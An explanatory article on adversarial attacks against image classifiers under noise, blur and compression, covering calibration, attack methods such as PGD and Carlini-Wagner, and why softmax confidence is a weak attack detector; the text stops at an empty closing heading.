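# Adversarial attacks on degraded inputs, and whether model confidence reveals them

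## Classifiers, confidence scores and the two kinds of damaged input

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as truck, airplane or frog. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as its confidence in that class. Sensor noise, camera movement and compression often degrade pictures before they reach a classifier, which then makes more mistakes. Researchers have also known since about 2013 that a person can make the network answer wrongly by deliberately changing a picture in ways too small for the eye to notice. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example.

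An obvious defence is to monitor the model's confidence score and hold back any image whose score looks low or unstable. Whether this works depends on what the score measures and how each kind of damage changes it.

### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each brightness value from 0 to 1, and the attack sizes below use the same scale. A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network's layers combine these numbers using weights fixed during training, and the last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter.

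The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

If a classifier gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by the total gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier therefore predicts the first class with a confidence of about 0.94.

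That largest probability is the softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for spotting a network's mistakes, and later methods have had trouble beating it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares it with other scores from the same single run of the network. One is the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, which is 3 in the example. Another is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. With three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equal. In the example it is 0.27.

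The three scores usually move together, but they are not interchangeable. If a network with a thousand classes gives one class a lead of 3 over the other 999, which all tie, the margin is 3 but the confidence is only 0.02, because the other classes' small probabilities add up.

The exponential also makes softmax confidence sensitive to the size of the logits. Doubling the logits in the example to (8, 2, 0) raises the confidence from 0.94 to 0.997 without changing the answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed the exponential's fast growth for the high confidence that networks give to inputs unrelated to their training data. When they fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

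### Calibration

Softmax guarantees that the outputs add up to 1, but not that confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as this match, so that of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

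This research often uses two public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. ImageNet holds millions of photographs in a thousand classes.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, but this long-repeated finding does not hold for all newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and found them underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was right on 86.2% of pictures with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant fitted on held-out data, easily corrects much of this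 miscalibration. It cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 and cannot change which class ranks first.

However, calibration is an average over a population of pictures, so a network can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs and still be badly wrong about pictures that someone has chosen or altered to target it.

### Corruption and attack

A corruption is damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruptions from adversarial perturbations by how robustness to each is measured. Robustness to corruptions is the classifier's average accuracy on corrupted inputs, with each corruption weighted roughly by how often it occurs in the world. Robustness to adversarial perturbations is measured in the worst case, using whichever change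 within a size limit most harms that particular classifier. To find that change, an attacker needs access to the network or at least to a similar one, while blurring a picture requires neither.

A small change to a picture can move a classifier's score much further when it is aimed than when it is random. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why with simple arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now move each value up or down by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. If each change follows the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by 0.96, about 55 times as far. This advantage grows with the number of values, so it is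 greater for larger pictures. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave enough like them, for small changes to the input, that the same thing happens.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure the effect of corruption. It applies 15 kinds of damage, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation pictures. Its smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, does the same for CIFAR-10. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) chose CIFAR-10-C for *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* because the classes and the task stay fixed while the pictures get worse.

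ImageNet-C has become a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets gathered from the web already contain many blurred and compressed pictures. A network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen such damage in training, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that it can cope with damage in general.

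### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make to an input. Researchers set it low enough that the true class should stay the same. Without a limit, the attacker's task would be trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. There are two common ways to measure the size of a change.

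The maximum-change norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single value. A digital picture normally stores brightness in 256 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to thousands of dimensions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, set the budgets that many papers now use: 8/255 in maximum change or 0.5 in Euclidean distance for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in maximum change for ImageNet.

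These limits allow quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. An attacker with that Euclidean budget could shift a single value by half the brightness range, which the maximum-change limit forbids. A result under one norm is therefore weak evidence about the other. Carlini and Wagner also caution that no such distance matches human perception exactly.

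### Three attacks

The most important attacks here all use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the picture. The loss is a number used in training that grows as the network's answer gets worse, usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. For each brightness value in the picture, the gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it.

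The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true class and L the loss. The method gives the best possible attack on a weighted sum but only a rough guess at one for a deep network. This is because a deep network's gradient changes as the picture is altered, and the method computes it only once.

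Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does look again. It takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection. Whenever a step leaves the budget, the method moves the picture back to the nearest point inside it, which under the maximum-change norm means clipping each value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around single pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that an attack using only gradients would seldom do much better. PGD is designed to reach a high loss, so it keeps changing the picture after the classifier's answer is already wrong, which affects the classifier's confidence.

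The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the contrast, PGD looks for the highest loss within a given budget, while Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that succeeds. In its Euclidean form the attacker picks a wrong class t as the target and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(best other logit − zₜ, −κ)

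where δ is the change to the picture and the logits are those of the changed picture. The constant c balances a small change against a successful one, and the attacker finds it by trial. The setting κ (kappa) controls how far the wrong answer must win. Go back to the logits (4, 1, 0) and let the second class be the target. With κ = 0 the second term stops falling as soon as the target draws level with its best rival, so the attack ends with a wrong answer that only just wins. With κ = 5 the term keeps falling until the target leads by 5, and with three classes a lead of 5 means a confidence of at least 0.987. The attacker can thus dial in the confidence of the wrong answer and pay for it with a larger change to the picture.

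The fast gradient sign method succeeds far more often when its single step is repeated. Carlini and Wagner tried to make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, assign images to wrong classes chosen at random. The one-step method succeeded 2% of the time and a repeated version 99%. Their own attack, which minimizes the largest change to any pixel, succeeded every time. A detector that catches only the one-step method has therefore been shown to work only against a weak attack.

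### Scoring a detector

A detector is a test that accepts a picture or flags it as attacked. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked pictures that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pictures that it flags. Suppose four clean pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four attacked ones have 0.97, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. A detector that flags everything below 0.85 catches three of the four attacks, a true positive rate of 75%, and flags one clean picture, a false positive rate of 25%. With a threshold of 0.98, it catches all four attacks but also flags three of the four clean pictures.

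A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined two detectors that could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of clean pictures, and they considered that alone a failure. Many papers now fix the false positive rate first. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, reports detection at the threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs. Accuracy would not help, because if one picture in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

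The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random clean picture has a higher confidence score than a random attacked one. In the example, the clean picture has the higher confidence in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a stronger attack gives its four pictures confidences of 0.999, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, the clean picture has the higher confidence in only 4 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.25. A detector that flags low confidence will then mostly flag clean pictures. Each AUROC applies only to the attack used to measure it, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose a different attack.

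Softmax confidence can also separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary pictures, but good results on that task do not carry over to detecting attacks. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, even though the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. When Kalita and Singh used it to separate clean pictures from ones attacked by PGD with a budget of only 2/255, the AUROC was 0.37. In roughly 63 of every 100 pairs of one clean and one attacked picture, the attacked picture had the higher confidence.

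## How noise, blur and compression change accuracy and confidence

Ordinary damage such as noise, blur or compression lowers a classifier's accuracy and usually lowers its confidence too, but by less. A detector that flags low confidence therefore makes mistakes even without an attack. It flags some images that are only blurred or badly lit, and it accepts others that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

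### How the corruption benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete units; and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera zooming towards the object.
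- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The 15 corruptions, at five severities each, make 75 damaged versions of the validation pictures. The program applying them varies the damage where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture. The benchmark also has one extra corruption per family, which is why some studies count 19 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these pictures, since the aim is to test networks on damage that was absent from their training.

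Severity has no unit, but peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, gives some idea of its scale. For brightness values between 0 and 1, the ratio is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared change, so a lower number means more damage. To match new corruptions to the existing ones, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) placed severity 1 near 25 and severity 5 between 12 and 14. The typical change per value is therefore about 0.06 at severity 1 and 0.20 to 0.25 at severity 5. An attack that changes every value by the maximum allowed, 8/255 or about 0.03, has a ratio of about 30, so by this measure it alters the image less than the mildest corruption does.

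Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Even after this matching, the new corruptions were often harsher at severity 5 than the standard ones. Severity 5 can also be too harsh for a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object.

### How far accuracy falls

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur. It averaged 77% over the 15 corruptions, compared with 55% on clean pictures, so a good part of the progress on clean pictures did not carry over to damaged ones.

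Noise does the most harm in more recent tests on small images. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) tested a cascade, in which a small network passes some images to a large one. The cascade classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was about 75% to 90% under weather corruptions and 38% to 58% under noise, depending on severity. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 74% on clean images to about 46% under the mildest noise and 10% under the worst. At high severities the large network lost its advantage over the small one, so passing images to it no longer helped.

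### Confidence falls more slowly

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as image corruption became more severe, for every method it tested. A user therefore could not rely on the confidence score to show how far accuracy had fallen. The study trained ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and measured calibration on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made from 16 corruptions at five severities. The table shows the expected calibration error for three of the methods. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the corrupted sets met or exceeded.

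| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped with mild damage but was less effective when the damage was heavier. Its single constant is fitted on clean images, so it corrects the network's overconfidence on them but not the additional overconfidence caused by damage.

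The ensemble did better because it averages the probabilities of ten networks that started training from different random weights. If two networks each put 0.95 on a different class, the ensemble's confidence is only about 0.5. Damaged pictures cause more of these disagreements, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage, so size alone did not explain the gain. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, although each network still requires its own full run.

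Not all later networks follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still found that classification error and calibration error generally grew with severity on ImageNet-C, but calibration held up better in larger models and in two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Hekler and colleagues later found that calibration error fell as severity increased in three even newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA.

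Image damage can shrink the calibration error of networks such as ConvNeXt, mostly because they start out underconfident, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily make attacks easier to detect. On clean pictures, ConvNeXt's average confidence is about 77% and its accuracy is 86%. Suppose blur cuts the accuracy to 70% and the confidence to 68%. The calibration error shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though the network is less accurate and its confidence has fallen only about half as much as its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that damage generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design they tested, though by less in the newer ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe damage.

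Correcting a network's underconfidence on clean images can therefore make its calibration worse on degraded ones. Temperature scaling raises the network's scores to fit clean images, which makes them too high for degraded images. For EVA, it increased the calibration error by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no scaling.

The reversal also seems to depend more on the training data than on the design. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older networks. They attribute the good results on ImageNet-C to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures. On unusual pictures, such networks will probably follow the older pattern.

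### Calibration and ranking are separate

A detector needs the pictures it should flag to score below its threshold, and calibration does not measure that directly. A network can be badly overconfident and still give its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones.

Under corruption, confidence remains better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than at matching accuracy. Kalita and Singh tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers whose calibration errors on clean pictures were below 0.02. Under the corruptions they generated, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy averaged 0.09. In a separate test of 14 networks on the full CIFAR-10-C, softmax confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.920 on clean pictures. Medical images show a similar pattern. When *CRS-Bench* (2026) corrupted pictures from APTOS, a set of retinal photographs,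 the calibration error of one model, LLaVA-Med, rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Across 43 pairings of model and data, the loss of calibration was only moderately correlated, at 0.63, with the loss of ability to tell the classes apart.

Some newer recalibration methods rely on how pictures rank by confidence. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give each picture its own temperature according to where its confidence ranks among a set of calibration pictures. They report lower calibration error than ordinary temperature scaling under severe damage. However, because each rank is relative to the calibration pictures, damage that lowers every score also changes the ranks.

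Recalibration can do little to fix a poor ranking of inputs by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but did not bring the classifiers any closer to declining exactly the pictures they would get wrong. Ensembles did, because they changed which pictures received low confidence.

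### Two small vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, so its confidence can be measured in two ways. A user can ask the model how sure it is, and anyone running the model can read the probabilities it gave to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared these two scores on Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

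The test used 100 photos of food, each with four possible labels. Ferdous damaged them in six ways that imitate faults in phone photos: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking then enlarging. Each type of damage had three levels of severity. Including the clean photos, there were 19 conditions, so each model gave 1,900 answers. The internal score was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

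Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 87% or above under five of the six kinds of damage. The sixth, low light, cut its accuracy from 99% to 22% in the worst setting, which reduces brightness to 15% and adds noise. That is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% in the same setting.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including the one in which it was wrong on 78 pictures out of 100. SmolVLM mostly gave no number at all. Only one of 15 trial prompts produced a confidence that a program could read. For Qwen2-VL, this is how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC:

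| Condition | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Glare, severity 3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking and enlarging, severity 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, severity 2 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severity 3 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean row is weak evidence because only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so the AUROC depends entirely on where that one picture ranked. The next four rows have only 7 to 13 mistakes each, but the internal score did much better in all of them. For SmolVLM the internal score was weaker, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, and in several conditions it could not be distinguished from guessing with the available data.

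The internal confidence score worked under mild damage, but in the worst low light, when nearly four answers in five were wrong, it too stopped reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. The uncertainty range for its AUROC included 0.5, or chance level, for both models. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points, while its internal confidence fell by about 6 points and its stated confidence by 3.

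Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with temperature scaling. A temperature of 0.5 fitted clean pictures best. Applied to a single probability, it doubles the log-odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.988. On clean pictures, where the model is right 99% of the time, scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. In the worst low light, the stated confidence was almost the same as on clean pictures, so scaling raised it from 0.87 to about 0.98, and the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Calibration got worse in five of the 19 conditions, all with accuracies of 93% or less.

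No other temperature would have solved this, because the original score barely changes as the picture gets darker. A single temperature can shift the score to match the accuracy in one condition, but the score will still be nearly constant across conditions.

The study is small, and the prompt may explain part of the result. To get Qwen2-VL to state a confidence at all, Ferdous showed it an example reply containing the number 85, and acknowledges that the wording may have encouraged the constant answers. Ferdous also cites a 2025 test by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which three other models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, remained overconfident under noise, blur and compression, and their calibration worsened as severity rose.

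*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that take in several kinds of input by making those inputs contradict one another. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% under this corruption, while its average confidence fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. Because the inputs were contradictory rather than blurred or noisy, this is only indirect evidence about blur or noise.

### Networks trained to resist attack

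Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. One might expect this to make the network's confidence more trustworthy under ordinary damage too. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks of the same designs, and tested the CIFAR-10 pairs on CIFAR-10-C at severity 4.

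Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as a network's average confidence on its wrong answers, and by that measure the adversarially trained networks were generally much less overconfident. That alone does not make the confidence score more useful, because these networks also tend to be less confident when they are right. They are also less accurate on clean pictures. WideResNet-28-10, a widely used design, classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training and 90% in one adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained version's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well on those pictures, with an AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.93.

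Under corruption, the adversarially trained networks had a better ranking than ordinary networks on average, but they did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, the corruptions that change a picture's colours. This may be because the attacks used in training make small pixel-by-pixel changes, which are more like noise than like fog that shifts whole regions together. The study did not test this explanation.

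The paper is inconsistent about how large the average advantage is. According to its results section, adversarially trained networks can better predict their own mistakes under common corruptions, but according to its discussion, both kinds of network do so equally well. A small advantage that depends on the corruption would fit both statements. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear how they behave in fog or poor contrast.

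### Honest pictures that mislead a detector

If a degraded image that nobody has tampered with gets low confidence from the classifier, a confidence-based detector will mistake it for an attack. The detector can also miss a classification error, because the classifier may be wrong about a degraded image and still have high confidence.

The same corruption can make a model unconfident on some pictures and confidently wrong on others. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) used a method that returns every class whose score passes a cut-off set on clean pictures. Under the most severe contrast change in ImageNet-C, 76% of pictures got no class at all. For the other 24%, the returned classes included the true one only about one time in five. With a moderate change in brightness, 6% of pictures got no class.

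Whether a model becomes overconfident on a damaged picture depends partly on the type of damage. Noise is especially likely to leave confidence too high, and in Kalita and Singh's tests average confidence under noise was 0.38 above accuracy. Severe low light also made the two vision-language models overconfident. For such cases, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, since darkness is easy to detect even when the model's confidence stays high.

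Even without corruption, overconfidence also tends to be greater on pictures that are easier to attack. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used the Carlini-Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change that would flip the network's answer on each clean test picture, then sorted the pictures into ten equal groups by the size of that change. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap was generally wider for pictures that were easier to flip. The exception was the most easily flipped group on ImageNet, which was fairly well calibrated.

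## Attacks on inputs that are already degraded

Attackers often work on images that are already noisy or compressed. This damage tends to help them, because it can leave the classifier closer to a mistake. Noise or compression added after the attack tends to weaken it by erasing part of the attacker's change, but an attacker who expects this can often compensate for it.

### Noise and aimed changes of equal size

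For a linear classifier with two classes, the decision boundary is the set of pictures on which the classes tie. This boundary is a flat surface in the space of all possible pictures. If a picture lies at distance D from the boundary, the smallest change an attacker needs to reach it has Euclidean length D.

Gaussian noise instead adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each of the picture's n brightness values. The whole change has a length of about σ√n, but most of it runs parallel to the boundary. The part pointing at the boundary is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. Noise therefore produces a mistake with probability

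μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Anyone who knows the error rate under noise can turn this round to get the distance, D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example in which the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and the classifier's error rate is 1%. The nearest mistake is about 0.23 away, less than half the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. If the picture had only three brightness values, the noise would have a length of 0.17, and the nearest mistake would still be 0.23 away. So a classifier of large pictures can look reliable under noise and still be easy to attack.

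In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how far an input must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. For linear classifiers, this distance is roughly √n times the shortest distance that changes the answer, where n is the number of brightness values in the picture. For CIFAR-10 the factor is about 55, the same as in the earlier weighted-sum example. They proved that the result also holds for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. They also studied an attacker who can only combine a limited number of randomly chosen directions. If the number of directions is 1% of n, the attacker needs a change only ten times the shortest one, which may still be too small to see.

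### Are noisy pictures easier to attack?

Noise pushes a picture away from a flat boundary as often as towards it, so on average it doesn't change how far the attacker has to go. For other boundaries, Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian distributions that holds for any classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of a picture's noisy versions wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. No other boundary shape keeps the typical noisy picture further from a mistake than a flat one does.

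With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23 at an error rate of 1%, 0.13 at 10% and 0.05 at 30%. The half includes the versions the classifier already gets wrong. Noise that causes many mistakes therefore also leaves many of the remaining pictures easy to attack.

Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula predicted the distance to the nearest mistake fairly well for the clean pictures they tested, even though neural networks have curved boundaries. They compared its predictions with the distances PGD found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with a typical length of 31.4 caused the network to classify it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found a mistake at 0.024.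 The formula can therefore make a picture look safer than it is, because noise may almost never produce the wrong class that is closest.

This argument covers only Gaussian noise. Blur, low contrast and compression change pictures in systematic ways, so their effect has to be measured. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested attacks under the 15 standard corruptions. The attacks generally succeeded more often under low contrast, frosted-glass blur, noise and JPEG compression than under brightness changes. The attacked classifiers keep adjusting to the pictures they receive, which gives an attacker another way to manipulate them, so a fixed classifier might behave differently.

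### Compression before the attack

JPEG compression saves space by rounding off fine detail. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that it also makes a picture easier to attack by shrinking the classifier's margin. In their tests, the attacker changes the picture after compression, just before the classifier sees it. They call this an attack on the compressed representation, but that representation is the classifier's direct input, so in the JPEG tests the attacker is changing the pixels of a picture that JPEG has already degraded.

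Their most striking result comes from a ResNet-18 that classified 79.3% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. According to the text, the fast gradient sign method cut its accuracy to 23.4%, and to 8.5% when JPEG came first. But their main results table gives 10.0% for the same plain attack, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to less than 2. A further test varied the budget and compared both attacks at each value:

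| Budget | Plain one-step attack | JPEG, then one-step attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 |

The gap shrinks in percentage points as the budget increases, although Evans and colleagues write that it grows. It does grow as a share of the accuracy left by the plain attack, from 9% to 16%. The larger gap given in the text may come from comparing attacks of different sizes. In the table, an accuracy of 23.4% is close to the plain attack's result at a budget of 0.04, while 8.5% is the result after JPEG at 0.06.

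Evans and colleagues report their attack budgets inconsistently. They say that budgets were identical across settings, but their list of default settings gives the one-step attack a budget of 0.01 without compression and 0.02 after it. For PGD, the list gives 2/255 and five steps without compression, and 0.02 (about 5/255) and ten steps after it. The results tables give different budgets again for the attacks without compression, and none for the attacks after JPEG.

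The gap is larger on ImageNet, where the plain one-step attack left ResNet-18 with 15.5% accuracy, compared with 1.5% when JPEG came first. However, the reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that the plain attack typically changed each brightness value by about 0.19, while JPEG and the attack together changed it by about 0.03. The plain attack's change is far bigger than any budget the paper lists, so the budgets in this comparison aren't equal either.

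A fair test also needs a control that shows what JPEG does without an attack, which the CIFAR tables lack. On CIFAR-100, the gaps of four points or less could come entirely from pictures that the classifier would have got wrong after JPEG alone. The ImageNet table includes a control, in which JPEG cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. But according to the default settings, the control used JPEG quality 25, which discards more detail than the quality 55 used in the attacks.

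In some results, however, models were more accurate under attack when the images had been compressed first. On CIFAR-100, PGD reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01% without compression and to 4.7% when JPEG compression was applied before the attack. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.1% and 8.9%.

The best support for the claim comes from Evans and colleagues' attacks on six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, with a stated budget of 8/255. Under PGD, the models' accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when the images were JPEG-compressed before the attack. This test also lacks a JPEG-only control, so compression alone may account for some of the loss.

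To explain the effect, Evans and colleagues varied each of 100 correctly classified images within a two-dimensional patch of image space. As JPEG compression got stronger, the classifier was correct on a smaller part of the patch and its average margin fell. However, they varied each image before compressing it, whereas their attack compresses the image first.

They also offer a proposition based on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. For a compressed picture with margin m, a classifier with constant L_f and a compressor with constant L_C, they state that the robust radius r, the distance within which no change can alter the answer, satisfies

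r ≤ m / (L_f · L_C)

The inequality should be reversed. Suppose the margin is 2 and the two constants multiply to 4. Leaving aside a small constant factor, a change shorter than 0.5 cannot reduce the margin to zero, so r, the distance to the nearest mistake, is at least 0.5. That mistake might be at 0.6 or at 6. Halving the margin halves the guaranteed distance, but does not prove that the nearest mistake is any closer.

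Even with the sign corrected, the proposition describes a change made before compression, while the attack happens afterward. It also assumes that JPEG has a Lipschitz constant, but JPEG rounds, so a tiny change in the input near a rounding threshold can make the output jump.

JPEG compression may well shrink margins somewhat, since other corruptions also make classifiers more likely to make mistakes. But these experiments suggest that the effect on ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers is at most a few points, and perhaps zero.

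### Compression after the attack

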